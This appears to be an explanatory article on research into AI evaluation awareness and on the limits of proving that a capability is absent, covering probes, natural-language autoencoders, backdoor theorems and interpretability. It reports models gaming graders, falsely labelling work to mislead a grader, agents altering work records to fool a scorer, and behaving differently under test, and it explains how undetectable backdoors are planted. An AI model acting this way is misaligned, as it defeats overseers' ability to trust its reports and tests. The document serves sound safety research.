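The simplest method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures awareness this way. It describes an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best AUC among nine frontier models on that benchmark was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents. Guessing would score 0.5. These scores show that models can tell tests from real use when asked, but not that they would have considered the question otherwise.

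Researchers can also search a model's chain of thought for remarks such as "this might be a test", usually with another model as the grader. Under the grading instructions in *Value Leakage* (2026), even hedged remarks count, but speculation about why a user is asking counts only if the model connects it to testing.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that written remarks about being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. The rate rose only from 2.3% to 4.5% when OpenAI's o3 model was given training meant to stop it from pursuing hidden aims, according to Longterm Wiki, an unofficial summary. Neither increase shows whether the model became better at recognising tests or just more inclined to write about them. Models that don't reason before answering mention tests less than 1% of the time, but *EvalDetectBench*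 notes that they don't obviously behave as though they were unaware of them.

Researchers can read a model's activations instead of relying on what it writes. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), linear probes separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. But the probes may have detected only a difference in style between the two sets of prompts.

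Steering, which means adjusting a model's activations, can show whether the model's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. Steering then made it behave during a test as it did with real users.

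Anthropic has suppressed features related to test awareness in its commercial models. According to Longterm Wiki, doing this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced how often the model wrote that it was being tested from 80% to between 0% and 40%, while misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that suppression made the model cooperate more with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. These results suggest that some good behaviour in tests depends on the models recognising that they are being tested. But suppressing these features can also affect other behaviour, such as a model's general caution about suspicious requests.

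### Putting activations into words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that, unlike a probe, needs no concept chosen in advance. It writes a description of whatever a model's activations contain. A *natural-language autoencoder* consists of two modified copies of the model under study, and it works like this:

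1. Researchers run the original model on some text and record its activations at one word, in one layer.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives those activations and writes a short description of them.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recreate the activations.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and adjusts the reconstructor to make them more accurate.

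The researchers score the reconstruction by how much it reduces the squared error compared with guessing the average activations. Suppose the average is (0, 0), the real activations are (3, 4) and the reconstruction is (1, 2). Guessing the average gives a squared error of 3² + 4² = 25, and the reconstruction gives 2² + 2² = 8, so the description captures 1 − 8/25 = 68% of the variation. The autoencoders in the study reached 60–80%.

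An accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, because the two copies might, for instance, have developed a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

A more serious problem is that the verbaliser invents things. Its description of a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. When the researchers compared descriptions with the original texts, general themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more likely to be true. But nobody can check a claim about what the model believed by comparing it with the text. The verbaliser's early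 training may encourage such claims, because it learned from summaries by another Claude model that was told to describe what a language model must be "thinking about".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested the method indirectly, by changing things that should make Claude Opus 4.6 more or less likely to believe it was in a test. They took 50 random points from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing test awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test.

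Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared how often its method found signs that Claude suspected a test, both in tests and in real use. The rate was 26% on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public programming benchmark, and 16% in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, though Claude never wrote that it suspected a test in the destructive-action transcripts. In ordinary conversations on Claude.ai, the rate was below 1%. In another comparison, the method flagged two of 50 coding sessions from Anthropic's own use, and both were about designing tests.

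The researchers then steered Claude towards or away from believing it was being tested, and the measure moved in the expected direction on all six tests. Finally, they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to sound more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same each time, though several of the falls were small enough to be due to chance.

Low rates are hard to interpret because the method counts a transcript if the description at even one of 50 points mentions a test. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test wrongly, the method would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake. Such errors can't easily explain the 26% for SWE-bench Verified, since they should also have affected the ordinary conversations. The method can also miss awareness. When a test gave Claude an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the method found less awareness than Claude had expressed in writing, apparently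 because the 50 points rarely fell in the relevant passage. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing tests, but they don't show how strongly Claude believed it was being tested.

The method has also revealed a model's mistaken inference about a user. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages, and in one case it replied in Russian to someone who had mentioned vodka. Its descriptions portrayed the user as a Russian speaker before the word "vodka" appeared, and Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". This led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. The developers had known about the odd replies but not the inference behind them, and the researchers didn't need a probe for "the user is Russian" to find it.

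The auditing game used a version of Claude trained to exploit biases in automated scorers. An AI auditor using the new method found the model's hidden motivation 12–15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

### Unwritten beliefs about graders

During training, Claude Mythos Preview received a task that prohibited macros, which are stored sequences of commands. It used one anyway and added a label to its program falsely indicating that it had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and to the label as a way to mislead that grader. Claude mentioned none of this in its written output.

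This is the clearest published example of a model holding a belief about a grader without writing it down. The false label is itself some evidence of that belief, since it would be pointless unless something was going to read it. But Claude could also have learned that such labels tend to earn rewards, without representing a grader at all. The descriptions favour the belief explanation, though they come from one selected transcript and a tool that sometimes invents details.

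The researchers tested a similar case in Opus 4.6 by changing its activations. They asked for a random odd number but included a formula in the instructions that rewarded even ones. Claude always gave an odd number without the formula and nearly always an even one with it, and never mentioned the reward. The verbaliser's descriptions included both the reward and a suspicion that this was a test. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did after random changes of the same kind.

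So a representation of what the grader rewarded helped determine Claude's answer. But Claude didn't need to infer what the grader rewarded, because the formula specified it. The effect also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of Claude.

Anthropic also estimates how common such beliefs are. Its system cards, the safety reports released with new models, describe audits in which Claude faces many simulated situations. A second model examines Claude's internal readings, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings link awareness of a test to something Claude chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for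 Opus 5.

As cheema points out, Anthropic doesn't report how, or how much, awareness changed the model's behaviour. A judge's opinion that a belief shaped a choice is weaker evidence than an experiment that removes the belief and measures what happens. The 43% figure doesn't mean that Claude was unaware in the other 57%, because scores from 2 to 5 can include awareness that had no visible effect.

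OpenAI relies more on written reasoning. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines *metagaming* as reasoning about how a grader will score, reward or monitor the model, and *oversight gaming* as acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure. OpenAI says evaluation awareness limits its evidence that Astra is well aligned. Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor than that of earlier models, so its written remarks may leave out more of what it infers.

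*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, applies this worry to one of OpenAI's main results. OpenAI had planted an unauthorised way to succeed in a set of difficult computer-security tasks. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to exploit it most of the time, but Astra never did. However, in at least half of the cases, Astra discussed in its chain of thought how its work would be graded. It may have avoided the exploit because it had learned to respect the rules or because it recognised the trap, and its score doesn't distinguish between the two.

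### The agents that studied their scorer

In the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents wrote openly about their evaluators. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", rather than by a wish to steal the answers.

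The agents had found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject any answer they had reached in the wrong way. If they had recognised that they were in a test without inferring what it was meant to measure, they might have submitted those answers. Their belief about what the evaluators wanted to measure affected what hundreds of agents did over several days.

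The belief was wrong, because OpenAI had not included that check. The agents got the idea from a research paper on the benchmark, which a person might also have used. METR could follow the inference because the agents wrote it down. The inference was mostly about how a program worked. The agents' stated reasons for altering records of their work concerned the automated scorer, not the people who might read those records.

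The agents worried about a scorer seeing their actions but seemed unconcerned that it might read their reasoning. METR says it doesn't know why, but suggests that training may have taught them this, since OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought. If so, the agents learned something about how their developers grade them without being told.

### Recognising a test or inferring its purpose

Much of this evidence fits a simpler explanation, that models recognise the style of test material without representing anyone's motives. Some of the verbaliser's descriptions of Claude's activations named a benchmark, as in "Consistent with swebench task format". A model could learn that format as readily as the format of a recipe. Rewriting test prompts to sound realistic, without changing the tasks, also tended to reduce measured awareness, which suggests that the awareness is partly a response to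 wording.

A study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI published in November 2026, gives some evidence that beliefs about purpose matter too. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they compared how six models behaved in a test of whether models respect warnings and in similar situations from real programming work. The models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0–83.7% of the test cases and 4.6–23.5% of the real ones. Yet they did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the reverse of the usual fear that models behave better when they think someone is testing them.

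The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain this. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. In the second case, a model might mistake a genuine warning for a planted instruction and ignore it.

If recognising a test were all that mattered, both groups should have done about equally well. But Hsu and Arnesen did not assign the beliefs at random. Some warnings may have looked more like planted instructions than others, which could have caused both the wrong guesses and the failures. Hsu and Arnesen also acknowledge that the test cases and real cases were only roughly comparable and that six models is a small sample.

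An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing style and purpose independently:

| What the researchers change | If the model recognises only style | If the model infers purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of a test, but not the clues to its purpose | Its behaviour changes with the wording | Its behaviour stays much the same |
| The clues to a test's purpose, but not its style | Its behaviour stays much the same | Its behaviour changes to suit the new purpose |
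| A real user's request, rewritten to look like an exam question | It treats the user as a tester | It can use other clues to recognise a real user |

Researchers with access to activations could also train a probe on several test formats to detect what a test measures, then try it on a format left out of training, much as Kwon did with different ways of asking for praise. They could then steer the model from one purpose to another and check whether its behaviour changes while it still recognises that it is being tested.

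A model that clearly succeeds at understanding its testers may still understand other people poorly. Developers and researchers have published a great deal about how and why they test models, and the agents in July drew on that kind of material. Someone who secretly wants to monitor a partner's phone publishes no comparable account of their methods and motives.

### What outsiders can check

Most of the evidence about activations comes from Anthropic's studies of its own models, and the company chooses which cases to publish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and autoencoders for several open models, so others can test the method on those models but not on Claude. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each set of activations it describes, so covering every word of a long transcript takes too much compute to be practical.

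METR had unusually good access to OpenAI's records, with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. But its investigators could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR said nothing OpenAI removed was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

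Outsiders can still test how models behave. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, an outside group, found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when they are being evaluated. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that offered an easy way to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

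The test took a couple of days and this comparison used only one task, so peralice calls the findings very tentative. Because the line stated the purpose outright, the experiment tested whether the models act on such information, not whether they can infer it. Earlier work summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. Fable 5.1 may therefore have understood the line as well as Fable 5.2 did.

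Evaluation awareness can also prevent an outside assessment. According to Longterm Wiki, Apollo Research could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6's alignment because the model's evaluation awareness was so strong.

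## The limits of proving that a capability is absent

Even if models never recognised that they were being tested, failing to find a capability would prove less than finding one. One convincing demonstration is enough to show that a model can tell a worried parent from a jealous partner, but showing that it can't requires a claim about every conversation the model could have, including those nobody has thought of trying.

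### What counts as having a capability

A single success is convincing evidence of a capability only if it isn't a coincidence. Suppose someone tells a model to output 57 whatever they ask, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model replies 57, which is correct, but the reply isn't evidence that the model can add.

Some philosophers deal with such cases by defining a capability as a conditional. They say a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, such as a certain prompt wording and the software around the model, it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that it is attempting the task. A tester checks whether the model is attempting the task by changing the input. As in Kunievsky and Evans's measure of intent, the output should change when a relevant detail changes and stay the same when an irrelevant one does. The model that always outputs 57 fails this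 check because replacing 23 with 24 doesn't change its output.

If a model counts as having an ability when any set of conditions brings it out, absence is harder to establish, because someone who denies the ability has to rule out every set. A failure may only mean that the prompt was poor. GPT-4, for example, did well on the faux pas test once researchers had reworded the question. An ability can also be hidden by a filter, which blocks harmful answers without removing the model's ability to write them.

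The definition works poorly for a model that has learned never to attempt a task under any prompt. Perhaps the model would still succeed if it tried, but it would be natural to say that training had removed the ability.

### What 10,000 clean tests show

Suppose a model shows no sign of an ability in 10,000 tests. If the ability appears in a fraction *p* of conversations, each test comes out clean with probability 1 − *p*, and all 10,000 do with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

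(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0003

If a capability appears in none of 10,000 tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its rate is no more than about 3 in 10,000. At any higher rate, at least one test would have come out positive more than 95% of the time. If people use the model a billion times, that limit still allows about 300,000 cases.

The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the tests can't distinguish between the two. An ability that appears once in a million conversations has a 99% chance of not appearing in 10,000 tests, but would still appear about 1,000 times in a billion conversations. Lowering the upper limit on the rate to one in a billion would take about three billion tests in which the ability never appears.

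The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and have the same mix of conversations as real use. Ten thousand rewordings of one question are closer to one test than to ten thousand. If the ability appears only after weeks of contact with the same person, and every test is a short conversation, the tests set no limit on it. They also set no limit if the model behaves differently whenever it detects a test.

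Testers also have to notice the ability when it appears. If they recognised only half of the cases in which a model inferred a motive, the limit would double to 6 in 10,000. If the inference left no trace in the output, clean tests would give no evidence that it was absent, however many were run.

Amodei made a similar point about jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving answers its developers tried to block. He wrote that people can find them only by trial and error, but that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all of them.

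### Rice's theorem and a finite network

Rice's theorem does not necessarily rule out a guarantee that a model lacks a capability. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are properties that either all programs or no programs have.

Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever prints the word "stalker". Someone could take any other program, silence its normal output and make it print "stalker" when it finishes. The checker would then show whether that program ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for all programs.

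Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly to a fixed language model. It covers all possible programs, including those that run forever, whereas a model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word. If the model's input and output are also limited in length, someone could in principle run it on every possible input and look at the results.

Checking a model's response to every possible message could in principle prove that a capability is absent, but there are too many messages to check in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible messages of just 20 tokens. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

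The theorem becomes more relevant when a model can write and run programs, because the combined system can then carry out computations with no fixed limit. Even then, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every program, and people regularly prove things about particular programs.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect efficiently

Someone with access to a model's parameters might find a shortcut that avoids trying every input. But cryptographers have shown that, under some common assumptions, no shortcut works for every network.

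Imagine a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a network to approve or refuse loans. The company plants a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change a few unimportant digits of an application so that the network approves it. Spot checks won't reveal this, because applications with the right digits almost never occur by chance. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved two theorems about what the bank could find out:

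- **If the bank can only submit applications and see the answers:** the company can plant a backdoor in any such network so that no efficient tester without the key could find even one application on which it differs from the original. This assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of online security already does.
- **If the bank has all the parameters and training data:** for two simple kinds of network, no efficient method can tell a backdoored network from an honest one meaningfully better than guessing. This assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

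A method is efficient in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The theorems don't cover a detector with unlimited time.

The second theorem shows that complete access to a network isn't always enough to find what someone has hidden in it. But it covers only networks with a single layer of randomly chosen features, which are far simpler than a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest trying to neutralise backdoors without detecting them, such as by adding random noise to each input. That can fail if the dishonest company knows in advance what kind of noise will be added. Further training may not help either, because backdoors of the first kind can survive it.

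Both theorems also depend on an adversary who chose a secret key and used cryptography to hide the mechanism. If a model developed the ability to infer motives by accident, nobody would have hidden it in this way. The theorems show that no efficient detector can work for every network, but they give little reason to think that ordinary training produces abilities this well hidden.

Some adversaries can't achieve this kind of secrecy either. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. To plant a backdoor this way, the attacker needs a training procedure that can learn from labelled examples which inputs should set it off. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the same rule, so the attacker can't plant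 a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded when the attacker's secret was a single position in the text. Neither did better than chance when the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem.

This is reassuring about one common type of attack, but it doesn't help much with unknown abilities. The defender needs labelled examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and nobody has such examples for an ability they haven't noticed. Kaneko also points out that reconstructing a backdoor is a different problem from detecting one.

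### When the search for a circuit is too hard

Interpretability researchers usually look for the circuit behind a particular behaviour instead of trying to certify a whole network. Even a network of 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, subsets that might be the circuit, but a large number of candidates doesn't by itself make a search hard. There are about 10¹⁰⁰ ways to arrange 70 books on a shelf, and a person can put them in alphabetical order within minutes.

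Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that many versions of the search for circuits are hard, including finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour. If a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, no method can solve these problems quickly for every network of a standard type. Some remain hard even when an approximate answer would do.

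These results concern the worst case, and the networks that training produces may be much easier to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues also found more modest questions that researchers can answer efficiently, and Anthropic didn't need the smallest possible circuit to find the two paths that Claude uses for addition. But the worst case matters more for proving absence, because a guarantee has to hold even if the model under study is hard to analyse.

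Researchers can make the search manageable by assuming that each small part of a network does only one thing. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that the search can then generally find only circuits for algorithms that somebody has specified in advance. That makes it a poor way to look for an undisclosed method. Anthropic's attribution graphs, published the following year, revealed methods that nobody had specified, so the problem lies with particular tools and may not be permanent.

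### Several explanations for one network

Even a successful search may find more than one explanation. Suppose a network has two inputs and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It might detect whether at least one input is 1 and then exclude the case where both are. Or it might detect two cases separately, one where only the first input is 1 and one where only the second is, and output 1 for either. Both explanations match the network's output for all four possible pairs of inputs.

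Examining a network's internals doesn't always settle which explanation of its behaviour is right. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes experiments on simple logical tasks, with networks small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the behaviour of one network, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the network's internal states. This goes further than the finding that separately trained networks can learn different ways to add, because here the competing explanations are of the same network.

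The result comes from experiments, not a theorem, and it depends on what researchers require of an explanation. Stricter requirements might leave fewer candidate explanations. Researchers could also accept any explanation that lets them predict and change a model's behaviour, even if it isn't the only one.

That is sensible for someone who wants to fix a model, but it weakens an argument that an ability is absent. Suppose researchers find a circuit that seems to show that a model's advice about installed apps depends only on the question's topic. If an explanation involving the user's motive fits the evidence equally well, the circuit doesn't rule it out.

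### Training a model to report what it knows

Developers could avoid much of this searching if they could train a model to report what it knows. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by the non-profit Alignment Research Center, explains why this is difficult.

In the main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", a model guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The model may have represented the theft in order to predict the picture, but a person watching the screen would believe the diamond was still there.

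To find out what information the model has about the vault, developers train a *reporter*, an added component that reads the model's activations and answers questions. They can check its answers only when people can tell what happened. At least two kinds of reporter would answer every question correctly in those cases. One puts the information in the activations into words, while the other works out what a person watching the screen would believe and reports that. Their answers differ only when people are mistaken, and in those cases people would label the wrong answer as correct.

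The same problem arises with users' motives. If developers train a reporter on reviewers' judgements of what users want, the reporter may learn to output what reviewers would conclude, even when the model contains more accurate information about what a user wants.

The Alignment Research Center wants a training method that works even in the worst case, so it keeps looking whenever it finds a plausible way for a method to fail. It presented the search for such a method as an open problem, and the example doesn't prove that none exists. Ordinary training might produce the honest reporter because translating is easier than simulating a human observer. Claude answered correctly when researchers asked how many characters were in a line of text, but they could count the characters themselves, so this doesn't show what a model would report when people can't check.

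### What can be proved

Researchers can sometimes prove that a network will never do something, as long as the claim is narrow and precise. The neuron worked out by hand earlier had weights of (2, −1, 0.5) and a bias of −1, and gave 1.5 for inputs of (1, 0, 1). Suppose each input can vary by up to 0.1. The total can then change by at most 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35, so it always lies between 1.15 and 1.85. This proves that the neuron never outputs zero for these inputs, even though there are infinitely many and nobody has tested them all.

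In a network with many layers, simple limits like these usually widen with each layer until they are too wide to be useful. More precise methods take longer. Still, the approach has spread to interpretability, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses it to prove guarantees about circuits that software finds automatically.

A larger obstacle is that nobody can define "infers the user's motive" as a precise condition on a network's numbers. Developers could instead try to prove something narrower, such as that a small change in wording won't affect the advice, but that guarantee would leave out most of what people worry about.

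Sometimes the input alone is enough to prove that a model lacks an ability, without any knowledge of how the model works. Suppose people with different motives all send exactly the same question about installed apps, and the model receives nothing else. On average, no model, however capable, can infer their motives more accurately than by always guessing the most common one. This proof no longer applies if the users' wording differs or the model can see their earlier messages. Restricting what a model receives may therefore be a more dependable safeguard than inspecting what it does with the information.

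### Nanda's case for imperfect checks

Some researchers had hoped that interpretability would provide the assurance that testing can't. They argued that a deceptive model can tell people whatever they want to hear, but that faking its internal workings would be much harder. Neel Nanda once believed this, but in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) he argues that this reasoning holds interpretability to a lower standard than testing, because interpretability has equally serious problems.

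One of those problems is proving a negative. Researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis, but if they find no circuit for deception, he asks, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" He doesn't know whether ruling one out would require understanding 90% of a model or 99.99%.

A reply to the essay suggests that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could get round this by running only that part, leaving out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another participant objected that existing explanations account for at most about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they address. A 99.9% explanation might also contain very many small rules that are harmless alone but harmful together, like the neurons for pointed objects and socks.

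Nanda doubts that simpler tools can provide certainty either. When a reader mentioned probes that had detected deception with 95–99% accuracy, Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models. He thought they might do so for a well-studied model in a well-understood setting.

He uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and he is writing mainly about systems far more intelligent than people. He is also unsure of his forecast, since large numbers of AI researchers might make discoveries he can't anticipate. His argument is therefore stronger as a description of what current methods can support than as a prediction about what anyone will ever achieve.

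Nanda still recommends interpretability, combined with other checks such as reading chains of thought, setting traps and looking for inconsistencies between copies of a model. In a summary of their July 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, Robert Wiblin wrote that Nanda considered the most ambitious version of the field probably dead. But Nanda said in the interview that he had become "a big convert to probes" because they work. By December, his team had stopped pursuing a complete understanding of models, according to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). The team now prefers methods it can test on current models, using measurable tasks related to safety.

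Combining checks helps most when they fail for different reasons. If two methods each miss 20% of hidden abilities, the combination misses only 4% when their failures are independent, but still misses 20% when they fail on the same abilities. Behavioural tests and probes, for example, could both miss an ability that nobody had thought of.
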